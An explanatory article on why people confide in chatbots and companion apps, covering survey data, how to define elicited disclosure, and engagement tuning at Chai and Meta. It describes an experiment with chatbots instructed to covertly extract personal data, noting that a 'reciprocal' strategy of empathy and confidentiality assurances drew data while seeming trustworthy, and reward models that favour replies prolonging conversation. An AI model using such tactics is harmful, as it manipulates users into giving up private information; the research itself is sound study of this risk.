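# Intimate self-disclosure to engagement-tuned chatbots and AI companions

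## Self-disclosure, companion systems and how often people confide in them

Self-disclosure means telling another party facts about oneself or one's experiences, opinions or feelings. For most of history the other party was a person, but since the early 2020s it has often been a chatbot, a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. Some people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. Some companies also practise engagement tuning, which means they train, select or design a chatbot to raise measures such as session length or return visits. It is therefore unclear how much of what people confide they would have confided without it.

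Disclosure is usually measured by its breadth, the number of subjects it covers, and its depth, how personal it is. Depth tends to increase from facts to opinions to feelings. A man who has lost his job would tell a bank clerk the fact, "They laid me off in March." He might save an opinion, "I think they were right to pick me," for a close friend. He may have told nobody "I'm so ashamed that I still leave the house at eight every morning," which carries a feeling. This order is only a rule of thumb, since the fact of a diagnosis can be far more intimate than annoyance with the neighbours. Breadth varies separately from depth, so someone who talks to a chatbot only about a failing marriage discloses narrowly and deeply.

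People seem to keep track of how intimate their disclosures are. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed fifteen users of companion apps. One was willing to talk about relationships, secrets and sex, but held back the deepest secrets and rated the rest "medium range".

People can share intimate information with a chatbot while withholding information that identifies them. In *AI is from the devil*, Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues (2025) surveyed 422 people and found that chatbot users rarely share personal identifiers or account credentials but often share details of their health, lifestyle, standard of living and opinions.

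### How a chatbot produces a reply

Today's chatbots run on language models, which learn from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could follow. The software picks a token, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. A model trained only to predict text would continue a user's message plausibly but might not answer it, so developers train it further on sample dialogues and ratings of its replies to make good answers more likely. Their choice of which replies to reward affects how warm the replies are and how often they end in a question.

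The model's input holds more than the user's latest message. It starts with the system prompt, which contains instructions that the operator writes and the user normally does not see. The conversation so far comes next. The software supplies it again at every turn because the model itself retains nothing between turns. Many products also have memory, which means the software stores information from earlier conversations and adds the relevant pieces to the input of later ones. When a chatbot asks on Thursday how Tuesday's scan went, the software has usually added a saved line about the scan to the input.

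A companion system is a chatbot offered mainly as a friend, partner, confidant or character rather than as a tool. The underlying model can be the same one that drives a general assistant, but with different instructions. Suppose a user writes that she and her sister haven't spoken since their father's funeral. If the system prompt calls for a concise, useful assistant, the reply will probably be a line of sympathy and some suggestions for getting back in touch. If it describes a warm old friend called Maya who is curious about the user's life, the reply will probably be a question about what happened between the sisters. In real products, the memory, the avatar and often the training differ too.

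Character.AI users can choose a character that someone else has made, or create their own by specifying a name, a personality and guidelines for behaviour (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*). Replika gives each user a single "friend" or "partner" with a customisable appearance and a memory of past conversations, according to a presentation by Michael Robb of Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates technology for children.

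People confide in both companion systems and general assistants, though general assistants probably receive more of these disclosures in total. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), published by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, Rainie and Husser surveyed 1,000 American adults who use chatbots for social or emotional purposes. In the previous six months, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI. Anthropic says its assistant, Claude, "is not designed for emotional support and connection", in a post about people using it for those purposes.

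People were confiding in chatbots before language models existed. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords and turned the user's statement into a question, so "I am unhappy" might prompt it to ask how long the user had been unhappy. Although ELIZA had no model of what unhappiness was, people wanted to talk to it in private, including Weizenbaum's own secretary, and this disturbed him. Replika, whose replies were far more fluent, reached the public in 2017. Character.AI followed in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. In November 2025, after lawsuits alleging links to teenagers' suicides, Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors. General assistants have meanwhile gained voices, memory and adjustable personalities, which make them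 more like companions.

### How many people confide

The best general figures for the United States come from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026* that about half of adults use chatbots. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, also from Pew, reports that 10% of all adults use them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, compared with 42% who use them to search for information. Among adults under 30, one in five uses chatbots for emotional support or advice.

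The Elon survey of May 2026 gives a much larger number because it defines companion users broadly. The polling firm YouGov screened 4,031 adult internet users, and 27% of them counted as "AI companion users" because they had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. These included discussing feelings and romantic chat, but also amusement, which two thirds of the group reported. Only 32% of the group had used a chatbot to discuss their feelings or things on their minds. That is just under 9% of online adults, close to Pew's 10%.

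In the same survey, 39% of the 1,000 companion users said they sometimes tell AI things they would not tell other people. Some of the disclosures they described were deep. One respondent hides depression from friends and family behind "a fake smile" but tells the chatbot how bad it is, and another vents suicidal thoughts to one. The 39% amounts to roughly one in ten of all online adults. The true share should be somewhat higher, because the survey did not ask this of people who use chatbots only for practical purposes, and they can also reveal secrets when they ask about a lump or a debt.

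DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026) put a similar question to AI users in general. In its survey of nearly 2,000 American adults, published in August, 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. DuckDuckGo has an interest in a striking result because it sells privacy products and runs its own AI chat service, which it promotes on the same page. The summary also uses loose wording, describing a 43% result for parents as things "never shared with another person", although keeping something from one's mother is a lower bar than keeping it from everyone. Still, the 32% figure is roughly consistent with the other survey. If about half of adults use chatbots, it represents around 16% of the adult population. Together, the two surveys suggest that between a tenth and a sixth of American adults have confided in a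 chatbot in this way, though neither measured how intimate the secret was.

Children's answers depend even more on the question. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covered 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of those who use AI, 37% had ever discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, but for most of them this was rare, with 5% doing so daily and another 8% weekly. A separate Pew report on teenagers, summarised in Silberling's *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (2026), found that 12% use chatbots for emotional support or advice. The first figure counts anyone who has ever confided in AI, while the second counts those who say they use chatbots for this purpose, so the second is probably the better guide to habit.

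In the Common Sense survey, 56% of children said they would take a personal problem to a trusted adult first, 32% to a friend and 5% to a chatbot. Among children who rated their happiness at six or lower out of ten, 16% would go to a chatbot first, compared with 2% of the happiest children. A single survey can't show whether unhappy children seek out chatbots or heavy use makes children unhappier, and Common Sense Media doesn't claim either.

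About a quarter of the 1,060 teenagers in Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, had chosen AI companions over people for serious conversations. The survey is still widely cited as showing that a third of teenagers had done so, but according to ScienceAlert's *Almost 75% of American Teens Have Used AI Companions, Study Finds*, it was a third of the 72% who had tried a companion at least once.

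Evidence from outside the United States is thinner. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 young people online around the world. A third said they had an AI companion, and about 93% had at least one strong friendship in person, according to a 404 Media report quoted in Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Most of those with a companion must therefore also have had a friend in person. In South Korea, a recruitment site asked 1,110 young job seekers in August 2026 whether they had ever confided worries or private feelings to generative AI, and 70% said they had. When worried, 26% turned first to AI, compared with 31% who turned to friends and 18% to family, according to Kim's *"사람보다 네가 더 좋아"…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대* (2026). The respondents all came from one recruitment site and have more to worry about than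 most, so they don't represent young Koreans in general.

### How much of the conversation is personal

The companies' own usage data seem at first to contradict this. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT classed only 1.9% of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% as games and role-play, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* reported that OpenAI's researchers called the personal share "fairly small" and contrasted it with research that ranks therapy among the core uses of chatbots.

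The survey and usage figures are consistent because surveys count people and usage data count messages. If ten users each send 100 messages a week, and four of them each send five messages about their feelings while the other messages are about other things, then 40% of users confide but 2% of messages are confidences. Neither percentage can substitute for the other. A small share can also be a large number of messages, since 1.9% of 2.5 billion messages a day is more than 47 million.

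The 1.9% also depends on how the classifier sorts messages. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* divides use into asking (49%), doing (40%) and expressing (11%). The definitions published with OpenAI's newer *Signals individual data* (2026) limit expressing to messages in which the user states views or feelings and wants neither information nor action. If a woman writes three paragraphs about her husband's drinking and ends with "should I leave?", her message counts as asking, and if she wants help with a letter to him, it counts as doing. Intimate material can appear in any of the three categories, and a count by topic or purpose will miss some of it.

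Estimates of how often people confide in Claude depend on which conversations are counted. In 2025 Anthropic classed 2.9% of conversations with Claude as "affective", meaning personal exchanges such as counselling, coaching, companionship or relationship advice. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%, according to BusinessGhana's *Low usage of AI for companionship*. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and found that roughly 6% sought guidance on what the person should do in their own life. The 2.9% and 6% figures are not directly comparable because they cover different categories. Health and careers accounted for more than half of the guidance conversations. Relationships accounted for 12%, or about 0.7% of the filtered sample.

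A third Anthropic figure is larger still but the least informative about intimacy. In its June 2026 report on economic uses of Claude, Anthropic (2026) classed around 35% of weekday conversations and just under 50% of weekend conversations as "personal". This category covers everything other than work and coursework, including recipes, travel plans and fan fiction.

Indirect evidence suggests that people are confiding in chatbots more often. The work-related share of messages on consumer ChatGPT fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025, according to OpenAI data reported in Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026), though most non-work messages are not confidences. Jessica Dai, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, analysed three years of Reddit posts about AI and found a steady rise in posts about what she calls emotional engagement with chatbots,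 according to Newsday. Part of that rise may reflect a growing willingness to admit such engagement in public.

On a companion platform, the proportions are reversed. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, 237 of whom donated their chat histories, 4,664 sessions in all. Users sought emotional and social support, for instance by discussing personal difficulties or health, in 80.3% of the sessions, and engaged in romantic or intimate role-play in 68.0%. People who agree to share their chats may be unusual, and words spoken in character are not always disclosures about oneself. Even so, these figures are much higher than users' stated reasons for using the chatbots would suggest. Only 11.8% of those surveyed named companionship as their main reason, but 51% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when asked to describe the relationship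 in their own words. Among those who had come mainly for entertainment and shared their chats, 80% had conversations that included emotional support.

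## When a disclosure is drawn out and when it is volunteered

A company that runs a chatbot can obtain a personal fact in four ways. Suppose a woman asks for help with a household budget. She has to give her income because the task requires it. She volunteers that money has been tight since her husband left. The chatbot asks how she is coping without him, and she describes lying awake until four, so the chatbot seems to have drawn this disclosure out. The company's software may also infer from her grocery spending that she is pregnant, which she never disclosed. Ordinary text supports many such guesses.

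Volunteered and drawn-out disclosures are the hardest to tell apart. One approach is to look at what was said just before. In *From Small Talk to Rapport*, Pineda, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had 50 people sort pipe fittings beside a robot arm that made small talk, and labelled an utterance as prompted if it directly answered the previous one. Such labels are easy to apply, but they only record the order of events. If a man has been waiting all day to tell someone about his divorce and mentions it when the robot asks how his day is going, his disclosure will be labelled as prompted.

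### Comparing two designs

A better test is what the same person would have told a different system. The elicitation due to a design is the expected disclosure under that design minus the expected disclosure under another design that serves the user's purpose equally well:

elicitation = E[D | design A] − E[D | design B]

Here D is some measure of disclosure, such as the number of personal facts or how intimate they are, and E[D | design A] is its average among people who use design A for a given purpose. Suppose 1,000 people discuss trouble at work with chatbot A, and 300 of them mention a health problem. Another 1,000 people, otherwise alike, get equally good help from chatbot B, and 200 mention a health problem. Chatbot A has elicited 100 extra disclosures per thousand users. Each person talked to only one chatbot, so nobody can tell which of the 300 disclosures were the extra ones, and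 the definition supports claims about designs much better than claims about a particular disclosure.

The condition about the user's purpose keeps required information out of the total. A budget tool that never asked about income would collect less personal information, but it isn't a fair comparison because it would be a worse budget tool. The condition also rules out absurd baselines, such as a chatbot that never replies, since nearly any chatbot elicits a great deal by comparison.

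The definition is also weakest where it relies on a person's purpose, because people often have no single fixed purpose. Someone who opens a companion app out of boredom may find after twenty minutes that she wanted to talk about her mother. A chatbot that asked fewer questions would have relieved the boredom just as well, but she might never have brought up her mother. The best one can do is name the purpose and the alternative each time, for instance "compared with the same chatbot without its closing questions, among people who wanted help with a letter". The amount of elicitation will differ from one comparison to the next.

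Researchers can estimate how much a design draws out disclosure by assigning people to designs at random. In *A Robot That Listens* (2025), a robot asked everyone the same nine questions, starting with ice-breakers and ending with deeply personal matters such as the most important person in their life. With some participants it only asked the questions. With others it also made small acknowledgements that fitted the mood of the answer, and with a third group it added active listening responses. Because everyone got the same questions, any difference in what the groups revealed would have to come from how the robot listened or from chance.

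Logs of ordinary use are weaker evidence. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that users revealed personal data in more than 35% of turns when using ChatGPT as a companion, compared with 18% to 20% when using it as an adviser or assistant. They also did so more often when ChatGPT behaved in a humanlike way (26% of turns) than when it did not (20%). Companionable replies may draw people out, or people with something personal to say may start more companionable conversations. Logs are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

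A comparison can also give a surprising result. Pineda and colleagues tested two versions of the robot arm, one of which shared many more details about its fictional experiences. They found that people talked about as much to either version but disclosed more to the one that shared less. By the definition above, the additional details had a negative effect on disclosure.

The definition does not depend on intent, though intent still matters for blame. If a designer enlarges the comment box on a form because it looks better on a phone, and people start to write longer and more personal comments, the box has elicited them. Similarly, training a chatbot to give replies that people like or respond to may favor personal questions, even though nobody at the company wanted the answers. Conversely, a chatbot built to pry elicits nothing from people who ignore it.

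### Hard cases

A doctor's intake form asks about drinking, medicines and sexual history, which many patients would not bring up themselves. Most of their answers are still required disclosures. An anaesthetist who doesn't know how much a patient drinks may misjudge the dose, so leaving out that question would make the patient's care worse. The test has to be applied to each question separately. If the form also asks for the patient's employer, and only the clinic's marketing department has a use for the answer, that answer is an elicited disclosure.

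A man might open an app and, before the chatbot has produced a word, type that he has been stealing from his mother. He may be volunteering this, since he might have typed it into any empty box. But the app's design can influence him before the first message, through the face on the screen or a promise that the chat will disappear. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) examined the framing of chats as temporary and asked participants how honest and comfortable their disclosures had been. If the man would have kept quiet in an equally useful app without the promise, the app drew out his confession even though the chatbot hadn't asked him anything.

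Whether the reply "That sounds heavy, what happened?" counts as drawing out a disclosure depends on what the user needs. Suppose a user writes that she has had an awful night and needs an email asking her manager for the day off. The email doesn't depend on what happened, so a chatbot that expressed sympathy and wrote it without asking would serve her equally well. The story she tells in reply to the question is therefore elicited. If she writes only that she has had an awful night, she probably wants to talk. Expressing sympathy without asking may then serve her worse, and the question is more like the doctor's.

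Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, analysed about 47,000 turns of conversation with three chatbots. Replika responded to distress chiefly with follow-up questions, while GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, leaned towards advice. The researchers label these questions "elicitation/probing", but think they help users work through distress instead of dwelling on it. They consider it a shortcoming that GPT-4.1 asked fewer of them over four weeks. They did not compare how much people disclosed with and without the questions, so they can't establish that the questions elicited disclosure in the sense used here. Still, their view usefully counters the idea that eliciting disclosure is harmful in itself, since good friends often do it too.

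A chatbot with memory may elicit new disclosures by bringing up earlier ones. Suppose a user told a chatbot last week about a quarrel with Tom. Today she asks for a packing list, and the chatbot ends its reply by asking whether they have made up. Anything she then adds about Tom is elicited, because the chatbot could have written the list without mentioning him. If she had come back to talk about Tom, the reminder would mostly have saved her from retelling the story. The quarrel itself is not a new disclosure in either case, because she had already told the chatbot about it.

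### Measuring disclosure

Researchers have three common ways to measure disclosure, and each misses something. The cheapest is a questionnaire. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) used three items asking people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how comfortable they felt sharing personal thoughts, feelings and experiences with chatbots. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues gave their Character.AI users seven items from the same instrument. These scales measure willingness, but people can feel comfortable and have nothing to tell, or tell everything despite feeling uneasy. What people report also doesn't always match what they write. But questionnaires can cover things a transcript may never reveal. For example, *Tailored to you* (2026) asked participants after five days of conversations whether they regretted sharing information about themselves.

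Researchers can also count the personal items in a transcript, such as a name, an age or a diagnosis. A count records behaviour, but it gives the name of someone's home town the same weight as the name of their abuser. It also depends on the length of the conversation, so a design that keeps people talking for twice as long may double the count even if they reveal no more per message. Unless someone checks the items, the count will also include any lies.

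Sensitivity ratings measure depth better. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) scored the information, thoughts and feelings in each message separately, from 1 to 3. Under its guidelines, "I'm 25, and I work at a local bakery" scores 2 for information, while a message about years of insomnia and several failed medications scores 3. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used a questionnaire and also sorted messages into high, low and no disclosure.

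People can apply such ratings consistently. In the robot-arm study, two human raters reached an agreement of 0.90 after discussing their differences, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. With ChatGPT as a third rater, agreement fell to 0.73. But consistent ratings can still be crude, since a three-point scale may put insomnia and a suicide attempt in the same top category. Raters also don't usually know what is sensitive for a given person. For example, they may not know whether a user who mentions his boyfriend is making small talk or revealing something that could lose him his family.

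### A trial with twelve chatbots

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether a chatbot's instructions can change what people reveal. The study combined four sets of instructions with three language models to make twelve chatbots. The models were a small and a large version of Meta's Llama 3 and a small Mistral model. The three benign chatbots had only the default instruction to converse with users. The other nine also had instructions to collect personal information in one of three ways.

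The researchers recruited 600 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept 502 after quality checks. Each participant talked to one randomly chosen chatbot about any subject they liked. They knew only that the study concerned their experience with the chatbot. The researchers explained the real purpose afterwards and let them withdraw their data. Software then counted the personal information in each conversation across 103 categories, from names to credit card numbers. One of the researchers also coded 60 of the conversations by hand, and the results agreed well with the software's.

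| Strategy | What the chatbot was to do | Personal information disclosed | Perceived privacy risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Converse normally | Close to zero for most people | Lower than for direct and user-benefit |
| Direct | Ask openly for personal information at every turn | Most, about level with user-benefit | Higher than for benign and reciprocal |
| User-benefit | Help with the request, then ask | Most, about level with direct | Higher than for benign and reciprocal |
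| Reciprocal | Help and ask, while offering empathy, other people's stories and assurances of confidentiality | Less than direct and user-benefit, more than benign | Lowest of the three that sought data |

The researchers had expected the user-benefit chatbots to collect the most, but they did no better than the direct ones. One reason may be that the two strategies overlapped in practice. In 54% of cases, the direct chatbots helped with the user's request before asking for anything, although their instructions didn't require it.

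Zhan and colleagues call reciprocity "the clear winner" even though the reciprocal chatbots collected less data than the other two kinds that sought it. They base this on how participants viewed the chatbots and how truthfully they answered them. Participants trusted the reciprocal chatbots about as much as the benign ones and found their questions similarly relevant and justified. They were also about equally unlikely to report giving false data to either kind. They more often admitted giving false or incomplete answers to the direct and user-benefit chatbots.

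The researchers checked a sample of these reports against Prolific's records and confirmed that 40 people had given false data. Of these, 16 had talked to a direct chatbot, 17 to a user-benefit one, four to a reciprocal one and three to a benign one. The totals for the direct and user-benefit chatbots therefore include an unknown amount of false data. Their lead over the reciprocal chatbots would probably shrink, and might disappear, if only true disclosures were counted.

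Because the three kinds of chatbot that sought data asked for it about equally often, the manner of asking probably explains much of the difference in honesty and perceived risk. One participant didn't mind a reciprocal chatbot's questions because it asked "in a polite and kind manner", but a few others found its stories about other people's experiences inauthentic.

The large Llama model also collected significantly more personal data than either small model, and it often asked several questions at once. One participant replied, "Those are a lot of questions, one at a time maybe?" The Mistral chatbots typically asked for personal data in the first two or three exchanges, then gradually stopped asking and just answered the user. The experimenters had the same aim with all three models, so the difference in disclosure is another reason to define elicitation by its effect.

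In a follow-up, Zhan and colleagues offered 50 new participants an optional form instead of a conversation, inviting them to give personal details for a more personalised chat. Only 12 gave any, compared with 39 of 40 people who talked to the large Llama's user-benefit chatbot and 40 of 43 who talked to its reciprocal one. Three people completed the whole form, and all three gave false information. People also gave more personal details in conversation. After the chatbot asked a participant seeking honeymoon advice how the couple had met, the participant mentioned that their own mother still opposed the relationship. The form's open question produced nothing more personal than remarks such as "I like country music". The comparison isn't quite even, because the form had a skip button, whereas a person in a conversation has to ignore or refuse a question. But the awkwardness of doing so may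 be part of how conversation elicits disclosure.

*AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), King's College London's press release about the trial, put the effect at "up to 12.5 times more" personal information but did not explain what was being compared. The figure doesn't appear in the paper, which shows the counts in a chart and reports significance tests but gives no averages by strategy in the text. It is most likely a ratio between one of the groups whose chatbots sought data and a group with a benign chatbot. People told the benign chatbots almost nothing, so even a modest number of disclosures would produce a large ratio. For example, five items are 12.5 times as many as 0.4.

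If the ratio compares counts, it measures how many disclosures people made, not how deep they were. People most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health conditions and income. Someone who tells a chatbot a dozen facts like their age or country may have disclosed less, in the ordinary sense, than someone who tells it one secret.

The trial does show that wording alone can change how much people disclose. All participants used the same interface, and random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much at the start. The comparison with the benign chatbots is also reasonably fair by the standard above, since participants could discuss whatever they liked with those too. *Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) also found that conversational strategy raised disclosure in an experiment with 84 people. However, its comparison chatbot also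 sought data covertly, and the researchers counted disclosed items without checking whether they were true.

Neither experiment shows that commercial companions do this. Zhan and colleagues built their chatbots to collect data, and paid participants talked to them once. A companion app might ask as many questions because questions keep a conversation going, or it might ask far fewer. To find out how much disclosure an app draws out, someone would have to change its instructions for a random share of its users and compare what they reveal with what other users reveal. In most cases only the company can do that.

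## How tuning for engagement can produce disclosure

Companies regularly test different versions of a chatbot on random groups of users, but they mostly publish results about engagement, not about what users disclose. Tuning for engagement could increase disclosure even if nobody measures disclosure, because replies that invite users to share personal things may also keep them talking.

A company can tune a chatbot for engagement in several ways. It can train the language model to imitate replies that kept earlier users talking. It can have the software write several replies to each message and send the one most likely to get an answer. It can run an A/B test, in which two random groups of users get different versions, and keep the more engaging one. It can also add features such as unprompted messages or an appeal to stay when the user says goodbye.

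### Chai's reward model

The clearest early account comes from Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with a language model they had trained further on novels, because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. They then added a reward model, a smaller model that scores replies.

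To train the reward model, they used past conversations on the app. Each example consisted of a chatbot's reply and the conversation leading up to it. In the simplest version, the label was 1 if the user then sent another message and 0 if the conversation ended there. Nobody had to read or judge anything, so Chai could use millions of examples. The trained reward model estimated

R(reply) = P(user continues | reply, conversation so far)

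For each user message, the chatbot generated four candidate replies and the software sent the one with the highest R. The language model stayed the same, but users now saw only the replies that seemed most likely to keep them chatting.

In A/B tests, a chatbot with a reward model trained on 12 million replies received an average of 51% more user messages per conversation than the same chatbot without the reward model. Irvine and colleagues claim gains of up to 70%. Each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain.

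They also ran a thirty-day test that compared three things a reward model could predict. Chai's app has a button that requests a different reply, and one reward model predicted whether the user would leave it unpressed.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
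| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most was the least effective at bringing people back. Chatbots "tuned for engagement" can therefore behave quite differently, depending on whether the company wants users to chat longer or to return later.

Irvine and colleagues do not report what the winning replies had in common, and they did not count personal questions or disclosures. They assume that people talk longer when they are enjoying themselves. A reply might have won by asking about the user's day, flirting or stopping a story at a cliffhanger. Conversation length also depends on more than wording, since conversations became 3% shorter when the researchers added a one-second delay to each reply.

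### A worked example

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to word a text to her brother. Reply A gives her the wording and wishes her luck. Reply B gives her the same wording and asks what happened between them. Suppose also that users continue after 55% of replies like A and disclose something personal in 20% of their turns, while they continue after 70% of replies like B and disclose something personal in 50% of their turns.

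If the user continues with probability p after every reply, the expected number of turns is 1 + p + p² + …, which equals 1/(1 − p). A chatbot that always replies in one style would then get the following number of disclosures per conversation:

A: 1/(1 − 0.55) ≈ 2.22 turns, and 2.22 × 0.20 ≈ 0.44 disclosures

B: 1/(1 − 0.70) ≈ 3.33 turns, and 3.33 × 0.50 ≈ 1.67 disclosures

Style B yields 3.75 times as many disclosures, because conversations are 1.5 times as long and users disclose 2.5 times as often in each turn. A reward model like Chai's would compare only 0.55 with 0.70, so it would always score B higher, whatever the disclosure rates. Reply A would have served the woman's purpose equally well, so the additional disclosures are elicited, even though nothing rewarded disclosure.

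These numbers are invented, but the 20% is realistic. *Bowling with ChatGPT* found personal data in 22% of all turns. The 50% is probably too high, since it is well above even the rate for people using ChatGPT as a companion. Real users also get tired of questions and run out of things to share, so neither probability would stay constant.

The result depends on users welcoming the question. If they found it nosy and continued with probability 0.50, the software would send reply A. Style B would still have yielded more disclosures, since two turns at a 50% disclosure rate give 1.0 disclosures. A company tuning for engagement would give up those extra disclosures, whereas a company trying to collect personal data would not. In principle, outsiders could use this difference to tell the two kinds of company apart.

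### Whether personal talk prolongs use

The example illustrates a more general argument:

1. Personal talk prolongs use.
2. Tuning selects whatever prolongs use.
3. Therefore, tuning selects replies that draw people out.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the two premises, because personal talk would also have to prolong use more than the other things a chatbot could do, such as telling a better story. That talk would also have to get users to talk about themselves. Still, if both premises are broadly true, the conclusion is a reasonable guess for chatbots designed mainly for conversation.

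The best evidence that personal talk prolongs use is a field experiment in South Korea. In *AI with Friends?*, Jeong and Jung (2025) randomly assigned several thousand users of a commercial character-chat platform to messages in which the chatbot mentioned an acquaintance, a friend or a close friend of its own. Mentioning these fictional ties increased engagement, mainly because the people who responded then talked more. Mentions of close friends did not consistently increase engagement more than mentions of more distant ties, and the effect did not vary systematically with the depth of the user's existing relationship with the chatbot.

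These findings are preliminary, and they concern personal talk by the chatbot, which does not necessarily lead users to talk about themselves. Someone who reads that a character has quarrelled with a friend may ask what the quarrel was about without revealing anything personal. Jeong and Jung measured engagement, so their results do not show what people said in the longer conversations.

Chat logs from people who reported harm provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Conversations tended to continue for substantially longer after messages that expressed romantic interest or friendship. The researchers point out that such talk could promote heavy use or result from it. Someone who already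 intends to talk to a chatbot for a long time may be more inclined to declare love to it. The sample also consists of extreme cases, and a declaration of love is only one kind of personal talk.

Zhang and colleagues found that people who had used Character.AI for longer also used it more intensively, and they suggest that use may reinforce itself. However, people who never came to like the chatbots would have left before the survey, so the remaining long-term users would show more intensive use than newer users even if nobody's use had grown.

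A company could run the missing experiment by adding a personal question to a random half of its chatbot's replies and measuring whether users stay longer. The twelve-chatbot trial by Zhan and colleagues can't show whether they would, because its participants were paid to take part.

### Whether tuning selects whatever prolongs use

Meta has published the most detailed recent account of engagement tuning. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of the language model behind the AI characters that people can create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to improve "user engagement breadth and depth", which are measures of use, not of disclosure. Breadth is the average share of periods in the test week in which a user engaged at all. Depth is the average amount of engagement, in an unspecified unit, among users who engaged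 at least once.

For each version, Meta gathered recent conversations and asked annotators which of two replies was more engaging. It trained a reward model on their choices, trained the chat model to produce replies that scored well, and tested the new version on users for a week. Of the eight versions deployed after the public launch in July 2024, seven increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in engagement breadth and 19.4% in engagement depth.

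Meta also trained a model, similar to Chai's, to predict whether the user would write again within ten minutes. It used this model, and another that predicted thumbs-up reactions, to help choose replies for the chat model to imitate. It did not train the chat model to maximise either prediction directly, because the predictions were too easy to game. For example, when the chatbot asked a clarifying question early on, users often gave a thumbs-up only to the final answer. The thumbs-up model therefore came to favour long answers over questions.

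Tuning selects for engagement imperfectly, because the reward model only estimates what users will do. A chat model can score well on it without holding users' attention. In Meta's twelfth version, the reward model scored the new replies higher about 71% of the time on prompts from users, yet depth fell by 2.9%. Meta responded by aiming for a rate of about 60% in later versions.

Some of the gains also had little to do with what the characters said. Allowing them to send pictures unasked raised breadth by a further 2.1%, although other improvements in the same version contributed. Over the fifteen versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and preachy replies became less common. Nie and colleagues tracked many other features of the replies, including emojis, lists and refusals, but they do not report how often the characters asked personal questions or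 how much users told the characters. They say that Meta filters out identifying information before training on conversations. This gives users' identities some protection, but it wouldn't stop the model from getting better at encouraging people to talk.

Researchers at Meta did count questions in an earlier experiment, and their result is the best evidence against the argument. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI assistant's replies would receive a heart, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. They then trained chat models that gave this prediction different weights, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. The model with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them in a live test. The gains were greatest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship,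 which probably also involve the most personal talk.

Yet both models trained to earn hearts ended their replies with a question about half as often as the baseline model. Users tended to give hearts at the end of a conversation, so training had rewarded goodbyes. In one comparison, a user says the day is going badly. The baseline reply ends with "What's on your mind?", while the reply with the higher predicted chance of a heart offers encouragement and a list of resources. The most heavily trained model sometimes said "bye" in reply after reply, even when the user hadn't suggested leaving.

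The argument therefore holds only for some measures of engagement. Rewarding continued conversation favours replies that leave the user something to answer, whereas rewarding hearts favours a warm ending and probably fewer disclosures. The company may still regard hearts as a sign of engagement. Han and colleagues found that users who gave a larger share of hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week.

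How many later messages the training takes into account also matters. Meta's character models learned from one reply at a time, so a question that increased engagement only ten messages later would have earned little credit. Future companions may instead be trained on whole sessions, as the role-play models in *DynSess* (2026) were. *DynSess* reports that this training encouraged the models to drive the story forward instead of passively responding. Human judges scored those models, so this was not engagement tuning, but a company could combine the same method with an engagement reward. A model trained that way might learn to ask about a user's mother because the question keeps the conversation going later that day.

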